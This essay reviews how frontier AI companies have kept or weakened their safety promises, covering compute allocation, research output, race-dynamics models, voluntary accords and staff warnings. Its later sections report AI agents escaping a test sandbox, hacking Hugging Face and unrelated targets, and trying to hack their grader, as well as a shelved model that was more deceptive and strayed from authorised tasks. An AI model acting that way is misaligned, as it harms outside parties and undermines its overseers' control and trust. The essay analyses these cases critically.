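The first reading fits the words best, but it leaves the schedule open. If OpenAI handed over five units a year, safety researchers would have 5 percent of its computing power in the first year and only 0.6 percent in the fourth. The company could also have meant to provide 1 or 2 percent of the stock in each of the first three years and most of the total in the last. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team which calculation applied.

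Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that OpenAI never kept the promise. The team got a much smaller amount through the ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but senior managers routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and Altman returned. Another said it had existed from the start. The sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their shares in the company, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

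A later investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz for *The New Yorker* put the team's actual allocation at between 1 and 2 percent, often on the oldest hardware, according to the summary *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*. If that is a share of OpenAI's computing power at the time, it is well below the 5 percent the team would have received in its first year under an even schedule. It would fit only a schedule that left most of the computing power until the end, and OpenAI closed the team after ten months.

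In the summer of 2024, OpenAI told a group of American senators that it was upholding the commitment, which it said had always applied to safety work across the company. The original announcement partly supports this, since it said many teams would contribute. But OpenAI promised the computing power for "superintelligence alignment", a much narrower subject than safety. If it counts tests of ordinary products towards the total, it can keep the promise as it now describes it without doing what it announced. On the most literal reading, OpenAI also has until July 2027 to meet the commitment.

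So OpenAI didn't give the Superalignment team what its members reasonably expected, and outsiders can't tell whether the company will keep its broader version of the promise. OpenAI refused the requests in the same period as the resignations and the team's closure, which makes this the clearest documented case of a frontier lab reducing its attention to controlling superhuman AI.

Computing power has other faults as a measure. Training a chatbot on human feedback makes it both safer and more useful, so a company could count the chips it uses for this as either safety or product work. Old chips do less work per hour than new ones. Some valuable safety work, such as planning how a dangerous model might escape, takes hardly any computing power. A small share of computing power is more worrying when safety researchers are asking for more, as they were at OpenAI.

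### What the labs publish

Papers are the easiest thing to count because anyone can download them. For the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, looked for papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse. They included papers from January 2022 to July 2024 that appeared on a company's website or whose first author worked there. They found 80 and assigned each to one topic:

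| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback, and improvements to it | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability: turning the numbers inside a model into concepts people understand | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness: preventing failures in unusual situations | 10 | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking by AI systems | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
| Systems designed to be safe from the start | 2 | 3% |
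| Making models forget dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% |
| Deliberately misaligned models for experiments | 1 | 1% |
| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 0 | 0% |
| Containing a model that may be misaligned | 0 | 0% |

The largest topic is also the most commercially useful, as InstructGPT showed. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour research that improves their products, their reputation or their ability to comply with regulation. Experiments on deliberately misaligned models do little for any of these, and could alarm the public and encourage new rules. A company that has demonstrated a fault in its own technology may also be more liable if the fault later causes harm. Delaney and colleagues therefore expected companies to keep neglecting the topic, although they noted that Anthropic had pioneered it and might continue anyway.

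The table can show a zero for a topic that a company was working on. Google DeepMind had built a set of tests called Melting Pot for cooperation among AI systems, but the search missed it, partly because the titles lacked the right keywords. An earlier version of the study left out relevant papers because of faulty code. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's post *IAPS* (2024), Arthur Conmy said one of the project's data files missed about half of Google DeepMind's work on the inner mechanisms of models. The study is a reasonable guide to which topics were popular, but a difference of two or three papers means little.

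*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) used a much broader definition. Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (the three labs, Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. With help from an AI model, they classified 1,178 as dealing with safety or reliability. After they divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, safety and reliability work made up 16 percent of the companies' papers and 12 percent of the universities'.

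The companies therefore look more attentive to safety than the universities, but their papers covered different subjects. Corporate researchers concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing, and left most research on bias to academics. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers, compared with 6 percent of academic papers, dealt with high-risk uses and effects after release, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Strauss and colleagues blamed both commercial incentives and the influence of people worried about existential risk, who see the model itself as the source of danger.

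The researchers found these papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords. The medical keywords included "hospital" and "clinician", so the search would have missed a paper on misdiagnosed patients that used none of the listed words. Companies can also study problems after release without publishing the results, especially if the results might help someone sue them. The low percentages are good evidence that outsiders can't learn much about these problems from company papers, but weaker evidence that companies ignore the problems.

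Some papers matter far more than others, so researchers often count citations too, but a single missing paper can distort the totals. The data Strauss and colleagues used lacked a proper record for the InstructGPT paper, which had about 13,000 citations. All the OpenAI papers in the data had 17,709 between them, so the omission cut OpenAI's citation total by more than 40 percent.

Secrecy can distort the share of safety papers in the other direction. Strauss and colleagues found signs that the companies and universities published less in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind, possibly because it didn't want to help competitors. Suppose a lab publishes 100 papers, 16 of them on safety. The next year it writes the same number of papers on each subject but keeps 40 about improving its models secret. The safety share of its published papers rises from 16 to 27 percent.

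Paper counts can also mislead if they leave out some of the places where a company publishes. Anthropic puts many of its alignment results on a separate website, so someone who checks only its main research page will miss them and may conclude that product news has replaced safety work.

### More safety work, smaller share

A company can do more safety work every year while safety becomes a smaller share of its work. Mentat notes a March 2026 report that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce that year. If the company doubled in size and its safety staff grew by half, OpenAI would have about 100 more people working on safety, but the safety staff's share of the workforce would fall by a quarter.

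Much of the growth is in sales. Sales and related jobs rose within a year from 17 to 31 percent of Anthropic's vacancies and from 18 to 28 percent of OpenAI's, according to *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* by Denain and Hutcheson (2026) of the research group Epoch AI. Research of every kind, including safety, made up 12 percent of vacancies at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. OpenAI's 21 vacancies in chip design were 3 percent of its total, which implies about 700 vacancies, roughly 200 of them in sales and 50 in research.

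Denain and Hutcheson point out that counting vacancies isn't the same as counting employees. One advertisement can lead to ten hires or none, and a company may find senior researchers without advertising. The figures still show how the safety share of a workforce can fall without anyone deciding to neglect safety. Hiring a salesperson in Tokyo lowers that share as much as hiring an engineer who makes the models more powerful, though only the engineer makes the alignment researchers' problem harder.

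Comparing the number of safety researchers with the number of people who improve the models is more informative than comparing it with the whole workforce. Whether the share or the absolute number matters more depends on the task. The number of staff who watch for misuse needs to grow with the number of users. A team looking for a reliable way to detect deception needs enough good people and chips, but it doesn't need to grow because the company hires more salespeople. It may have less time to succeed, though, if the number of researchers building more powerful models is growing faster than the team.

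Some organisations combine many measures into a single grade. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies in six areas, from technical research to governance. Anthropic came first overall and led in five areas, while OpenAI led in risk assessment because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with more varied outside testers. The overall grade is harder to manipulate than a headcount, since a company would have to look good in several areas. But the grade also depends on how the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in 2023, weighs openness against research and formal rules. A company's rank also depends on how its competitors perform. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in this edition, but one of those places came from xAI's fall from fourth to seventh.

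## How competition affects safety promises

A company can believe that AI might kill everyone and still cut back the work that could prevent it, because a less careful competitor might otherwise build the technology first. A simple mathematical model from 2013 explains how this could happen. Amodei thinks competition can also make companies more careful. The promises companies have made and rewritten since 2023 offer some evidence about which effect is stronger.

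### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

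Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone else's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can accept defeat. That is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it, because the leader's AI works with probability *s*. Or it can win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which is worth about *s* − *d*. It will cut if

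*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*.

To avoid a challenge, the leader must therefore keep its safety at or below *d*/*e*, its lead divided by its rival's enmity. If *d*/*e* is greater than 1, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If the leader chose a safety of 0.6 instead, the second team would get a payoff of 0.3 by accepting defeat and about 0.4 by cutting its own safety to 0.4 and winning, so it would cut. The leader would then cut its safety slightly to regain the lead, and the second team would cut again. The cuts stop when the leader's safety reaches 0.4, because the second team then gets 0.2 whether it accepts defeat or wins.

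The leader's own enmity doesn't appear in the formula, so a leader that would be happy for someone else to win might still end up at 0.4. At each step, it chooses between winning with slightly less safety and losing to a team with much less. A company that takes the danger seriously can therefore end up cutting its precautions.

Leads vary, so Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk over all the capabilities that teams might have. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1:

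| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity increase the risk, as one would expect, but more surprisingly, so does knowledge. A team that knows it is 0.2 behind knows exactly how much safety it has to give up to win, while a team that knows nothing gives up less because cutting safety would bring only a small and uncertain improvement in its chances.

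### What the model leaves out

The 2013 model treats AI development as a race with a single finish line and no regulator. Teams earn no money along the way and can't make enforceable agreements. Armstrong and colleagues listed other simplifications themselves, such as giving every team the same level of enmity and leaving out uncertainty about how safe a system is. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, a reader proposed adding a government regulator and argued that teams may need some kinds of safety just to make an AI that works in the real world.

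A team's incentive to be careful also depends on who suffers from an accident. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that a disaster in the 2013 model is equally bad for every team. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead describes a race over many rounds, in which careful teams pay more and move more slowly, but a careless team bears the risk itself. AI companies face both kinds of accident. A company whose model breaks into someone's computers may have to pay for the damage, which gives even a selfish company a reason to be careful. Liability provides no such reason in the case of extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

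The teams in the model also agree about the danger, but real companies don't. A chief executive who thinks an AI takeover is preposterous sees no loss in skipping precautions against it, so he will cut more of them than the formula predicts.

A dangerous race is harder to explain when the possible disaster is worse. Enmity measures how bad a competitor considers a rival's success compared with a disaster. If the disaster is human extinction, even a hated rival's success should look good by comparison, so enmity should be close to 0, and a leader with a modest lead could take every safety precaution. For the race to stay dangerous, someone close behind has to doubt the risk or think the leader's victory would be nearly as bad as extinction. Warnings that authoritarian states might win encourage the second belief.

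*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It starts from the standard economic result that a rational investor facing a possible catastrophe will usually wait. In its model, a big enough prize for coming first removes the value of waiting, and the players race as if the catastrophe were impossible, however large it is. The outcome depends largely on whether a player who holds back makes the disaster less likely or only lets somebody else cause it.

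*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in a racer's interest at all. The case for racing resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The paper responds that people overestimate the benefits of winning, and that when a government or company speeds up for fear of a rival, the rival becomes more likely to race too.

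### Amodei's "race to the top"

Amodei founded Anthropic partly on the theory that a careful company could improve how its competitors behave. In his November 2026 essay on pacing, he describes how this "race to the top" works. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and becomes known for it. Thousands of candidates apply for jobs, many because of such practices. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down what made the difference. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Competitors can also copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

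The theory changes the race model's assumption that safety precautions only slow development. Suppose a good reputation attracts enough talented engineers to recover half the speed lost to precautions. A rival would then have to give up twice as much safety to overtake, and in the earlier example the leader's safety would double to 0.8. If reputation recovered all the lost speed, nobody would have any reason to cut safety.

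A candidate who has read a company's published policy still can't find out whether testers had three months or three days to test its last model.

Amodei concedes that commercial competition also drives a "very real" race to the bottom. He admits that his strategy works best for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up everyone else. Speeding up others is a serious drawback by his own standards, since he now wants the whole field to slow down. As Anthropic's chief executive, he is not a neutral judge of its record, but he thinks that record justifies the strategy overall and says the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

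The best evidence for his theory is that other companies copied Anthropic's scaling policy. Anthropic published the policy, which tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities, in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind and Meta followed with their own frameworks in May 2024 and early 2025. The companies may have done this partly to attract recruits, but governments also influenced them. Britain asked companies to publish safety policies before its November 2023 summit, and in 2024 many companies promised governments that they would write such frameworks.

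### The rush after ChatGPT

According to a 2024 article in *Time*, Anthropic finished training the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022 and kept it private, partly because it feared starting a race. The race began anyway after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

Within weeks, Google's managers declared a "code red". *The New York Times* reported in January 2023 that Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI, and had set up a "green lane" to get products through its reviews faster. Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot the next month. Nadella said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance". The *Times* later reported that another Microsoft executive had told colleagues it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things they could fix later.

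In April 2023 *Bloomberg* reported that some Google employees who tested the company's chatbot, Bard, had begged the company not to launch it. One called it "a pathological liar". *Bloomberg* also reported that the head of the responsible AI group had overruled her staff's risk evaluation, which had found that Bard wasn't ready. She replied that senior managers had made the decision together, and that Google was releasing Bard only as a limited experiment.

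Google had been the more cautious company, but it changed its policy within weeks of a competitor's success, much as the race model predicts. Its chatbot, Bard, made things up, but nobody thought it might escape human control, so Google could reasonably accept a higher risk of embarrassment without accepting a higher risk of catastrophe. The danger is that the same managers would later face the same pressure when making decisions about more powerful models.

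Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after journalists noticed that Bard had got a fact about a telescope wrong in Google's own advertisement. Investors may have been reacting to the error itself, which would support the idea of a race to the top, or to the impression that Google was losing to Microsoft. In the second case, the loss gave Google a reason to hurry.

### Shorter tests and late reports

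OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent more than six months testing and adjusting it before releasing it. By April 2025, the company had cut its testing time from months to days, the *Financial Times* reported. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, that the company's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and suggested that descriptions of reduced testing weren't very fair.

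A shorter test isn't always worse. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had automated some of its tests, and a computer can run thousands of test questions on a model overnight. But someone who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities had come to light only after two months. Automated tests look for problems their designers thought of, and people need time to find others.

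The timing fits the formula in the race model. When OpenAI was testing GPT-4, no competitor had released anything as good, so OpenAI could give up some of its lead to work on safety. By April 2025, many people considered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the most capable model on the market, according to Obsolete. Other things had also changed, including the number of models OpenAI released each year, so the timing alone is weak evidence for the race model.

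Companies were also late with their safety reports, which describe how they tested a model and what they found. OpenAI had promised governments in 2024 that it would publish such results. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a report, saying it was "not a frontier model". It had earlier released Deep Research, a web-searching tool, weeks before publishing a report in which it called the tool a frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report and published a short one weeks later. *Fortune* reported that the delay broke Google's promises to the White House and at an international summit, while Google said the early release was experimental.

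Words like "frontier" and "experimental" let a company decide when its promise applies. OpenAI's distinction was sensible in principle, since a cheaper version of an old model doesn't need months of study. The same defence is harder to make for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it was one of the best models in the world and the public was already using it.

Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarises a newer *New York Times* report on the months before OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to the report, which is based on company emails, OpenAI staff had raised concerns about its models' cybersecurity, and executives had pressed for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks.

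### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI, by contrast, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after alignment tests, Reuters reported on 28 September. It had planned to release the model in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said the model had not met the company's standards. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

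This decision is the best counterexample to the race model in OpenAI's history. The company gave up a finished product, with competitors close behind, because of the kind of fault alignment researchers worry about. Customers wouldn't necessarily have noticed the deception, so the decision was more than ordinary quality control.

OpenAI gave up little, though. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited about a month longer than planned. Basu (2026) noted in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that on the day after the Reuters report, OpenAI presented products that would make AI more persistent and independent, including a new personal assistant. Altman also said the company would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", while it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private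 investors.

The many-round model in *To regulate or not* explains the decision better than the 2013 model. In the many-round model, a careless company suffers for its carelessness, as OpenAI just had. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. Another escape would have meant more lawsuits and perhaps stricter laws. OpenAI's safety staff may have won the argument on the merits, but the summer's accidents had made it much easier for managers to agree with them.

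### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test models before release, have outsiders look for faults, protect model weights from theft and report publicly on what the models could do. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies on what they had disclosed about keeping these promises. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, and the average was just over 50 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero. A low score may mean only that a company disclosed little, and companies have good security reasons not to reveal how they protect their weights. Because the study relied on public disclosures, it measured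 openness better than it measured the safety work itself. OpenAI came first in the same year that the *Financial Times* reported it was giving testers only days.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, a slightly different group from the earlier sixteen, went further and promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. If a company couldn't keep a model below its thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. This committed companies to falling behind their competitors if necessary, but each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them.

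OpenAI and Google were among the companies that lobbied against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made some of the voluntary commitments compulsory, as Obsolete reported. Anthropic asked for changes and then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. If competition forces worried companies to cut corners, they should welcome a law that also binds their competitors. A company can still oppose a particular bill because it thinks the rules are bad or that foreign rivals would escape them. But opposition to SB 1047 weakens the excuse that a company would be more careful if everyone had to be.

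California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. In 2025 he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company can still rewrite its framework if it explains why. The law makes safety promises more reliable, but it also gives companies' lawyers a reason to advise against precise ones.

President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to give the government the results of certain safety tests. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025, but in June 2026 he created a voluntary review of the most advanced models before their release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026).

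### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies have made their safety promises depend partly on what competitors do. In its October 2024 scaling policy, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, which allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

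The argument for these clauses is that one company's caution achieves little once a reckless competitor has released the same thing. This is a good argument about misuse, because a criminal who can already get help with a virus from one chatbot gains little from a second. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because every badly controlled system adds to the risk. If two systems each have an independent 10 percent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 19 percent.

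Each company also judges its competitors' safeguards from outside, and has a commercial interest in finding them inadequate. If several companies have such clauses, one careless release could allow all of them to relax their own safeguards. The requirement to announce an adjustment is therefore the most useful part of OpenAI's version, since it lets outsiders object before the next company follows.

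In February 2026 Anthropic changed its policy more fundamentally. The 2023 version had committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. *Time* reported that under the new version, Anthropic promised to delay development only if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that there was a significant risk of catastrophe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that Anthropic stopping while competitors continued would help nobody. In place of the earlier commitment, the company promised regular reports on the risks of its models, with some outside review, and a published plan for improving its safeguards.

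Kaplan's reasoning matches the race model, and it may well be right about what a single company can achieve. The leader has room to delay, while a company in third place mostly doesn't. But the condition gives the least protection when it matters most, which is when the two leading companies are level. Each can then honestly say that it isn't ahead, so neither has to delay. The 2013 formula likewise gives a safety level of 0 when the lead is 0.

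Anthropic's change also raises doubts about the race to the top. Its original policy was the practice that competitors had copied most visibly, yet Anthropic gave up the hardest part of it because those competitors hadn't followed it far enough. Seven months later, Amodei called for the whole industry to pace itself, which is consistent with the view that one company can't do it alone.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near dangerous thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. They called this "moving the goalposts". Anthropic got the best grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C.

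Several of the seven reviewers were already very worried about advanced AI, so another panel might have given higher grades. Changes to the companies' pledges are easier to check because the old and new documents are public. Meta, for example, promised to stop developing a critical-risk model, then revised the pledge to let development continue under certain conditions.

Mistral, a French developer that received a failing grade, told Axios that the index penalised open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. That complaint may be fair with respect to Mistral's own grade, but it has no bearing on the four companies' pause pledges. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, saw it as an encouraging sign that five of the nine companies had completed its survey after showing little or no interest at first. He said this "shows that they care". Completing a survey is much easier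 for a company than pausing, so companies could be expected to keep up this good practice even while racing each other.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, six companies made a new set of safety promises at the White House. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI and SpaceX, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The term "super intelligence" in the accord's name comes from an order Trump signed the same day to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language. The White House announced the order in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

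The text fits on one page, apart from the signatures. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control and audit:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and after release, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. It makes sure that they don't hack into systems.
- **An internal team.** These staff check that the controls and monitoring work, and that someone fixes the problems they find.
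- **An external auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors oversee the people who run the controls, and receive reports from them and from both sets of auditors.

The arrangement resembles how companies guard against accounting fraud. Each layer checks the one before it, so a manager who wants to hide a failed test has to deceive several groups. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

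Deutscher (2026) pointed out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that leading labs already had controls of the first kind. The model behind the Hugging Face breach had got round one of them. The outside auditor and the board committee are therefore the more valuable layers, because they might warn a company before an accident that its controls don't work.

The accord doesn't require companies to slow down or to withhold a model that fails an audit, and it sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", but safety advocates replied that this isn't the same as enforceable, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Companies also appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).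 Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but those auditors must follow legal standards, and a regulator inspects them. In September, California became the first state to pass a law on standards for AI audits, but there was no federal equivalent.

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wanted the auditors to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. Sacks thought existing laws would punish companies that neglected security. According to The News International, advocates replied that those laws apply only after the damage is done, which is too late if a disaster leaves nobody able to sue.

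An audit also does much less to ease the race if only the company's own board sees the findings, because they can't reassure a competitor. In the 2013 model, the leader cuts its safety because it expects its rival to cut further. If each could see trustworthy evidence that the other was keeping its precautions, both would have less reason to cut theirs.

A shared testing body might do better. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one in September that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, who based it on the industry body that supervises American stockbrokers. The talks had begun before September's calls for a slowdown. Such a body would need to be careful about what it told companies, since the 2013 model also implies that telling them exactly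 how far ahead their rivals are could make the race more dangerous.

Amodei and Zuckerberg each called the accord "a start". The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, and on 3 December it agreed the first deadlines with the six companies. Each company must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The wording on board committees is softer, and says the companies "will aim" to convene them by 31 January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitments are still voluntary. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, found no date by which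 the auditors have to finish, so a company could meet every deadline before its auditor had completed an assessment.

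## How incidents and employees changed what executives said

OpenAI employees publicly warned about safety in 2024 and again in 2026. In 2024 the company responded by changing its exit contracts and committees. In 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI development might have to slow down, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic dropped his objection to slowing. By then AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, and several chief scientists had joined in the warnings.

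### From researcher to chief executive

A researcher who finds something alarming in a model usually tells her manager. He can fix the problem, pass it on or let it drop, and so can everyone above him, most of whom have a launch date to meet. Each person who passes it on leaves out some of her evidence, until the chief executive may hear only that some staff are uneasy. *The New York Times* reported that in the months before July 2026, OpenAI staff raised concerns about their models' cybersecurity while executives pressed for faster testing. The concerns either didn't reach those executives or didn't persuade them.

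A worried employee can also go public by resigning, signing a letter or talking to a journalist. The chief executive will then hear about it, and so will customers, politicians and the engineers he hopes to hire. But she risks her job and perhaps her shares, and her duty of confidentiality often stops her from describing what worried her, which leaves outsiders with only her word that there is a problem.

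### What OpenAI conceded in 2024

Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, complained publicly that the company had put products ahead of safety, but he gave few details. That month *Vox* reported that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the clause, and OpenAI released former staff from it.

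On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them stayed anonymous. They asked AI companies to:

- stop forbidding or punishing criticism about risks;
- give staff an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation;
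- let staff discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against anyone who reveals confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had largely conceded the first point already. On the second, it said it had an anonymous hotline, though the signatories also wanted a route to people outside the company. It made no promise on the last point, but California's SB 53 later protected some safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities. OpenAI also set up a safety committee of directors in May 2024 that included Altman. He left it in September, when the company made it independent and said the committee could delay releases.

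These concessions probably made it easier for staff to speak out in 2026. But the signatories had asked for a right to warn, which a company can grant without accepting any particular warning, and none of OpenAI's concessions required it to slow down. In January 2025 Altman wrote that the company was turning its aim towards superintelligence.

The critics of 2024 also had no accident to cite. Leike's team had studied systems that didn't exist yet, so an executive could honestly answer that the company's current products were behaving well enough.

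### The break-in at Hugging Face

That answer became much harder to give in late July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed what it called a "significant security incident". It had been testing the hacking abilities of its models, which according to ABC7 included the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that only OpenAI's staff could use. The agents got out of the test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers.

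Amodei later described a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. Ten years earlier, he and his co-authors had imagined a robot that switches off its vision so that it sees no mess. Attacking the grader is a similar kind of cheating, but these agents also damaged a company that had nothing to do with the test.

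About a week after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said that three of its models had hacked into three organisations during tests. Meta disclosed its own case in early August. Some observers pointed out that the OpenAI and Anthropic tests ran with some safeguards switched off. That is a good reason not to assume that the same models would do this in ordinary use, but it doesn't explain why the agents targeted organisations that nobody had told them to attack.

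The disclosures also gave worried researchers real cases they could cite without leaking anything, because the companies had published the basic facts themselves.

### A request that executives could sign

On 28 July, about a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build technical and governance "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories wanted the option in case they needed it later, and Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stressed that they were not calling for a slowdown now.

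They wrote, without mentioning the break-in, that companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. They added that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone.

The number of signatures rose from 1,134 on the first day to 1,171 on the statement's website, and later reports put it above 1,300. Amodei and two other Anthropic co-founders, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, signed. *Pacing the Frontier* also lists Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI; Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist; and Anca Dragan, who runs AI safety and alignment at Google. Summer Yue, Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk, and Leike, by then at Anthropic, also signed.

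The statement's signatories included senior people in the industry. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at another lab, said he had signed because it would help establish "common knowledge". Researchers at each company might be willing to slow down if the others did, but they can't act on that until they know the others are willing, and know that the others know they are willing too. A public list of names lets everyone see this at the same time. Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

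OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Meta declined to comment, and Google didn't immediately reply, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Altman said in a podcast interview the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare for the new capabilities. He linked this to the models that had escaped.

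The statement was easy for companies to endorse because its signatories had addressed the government, and no company would have to do anything until somebody had built the tools. In that respect it was like the 2024 letter, but a chief executive who endorsed this statement had to talk about speed.

### Coxon's resignation

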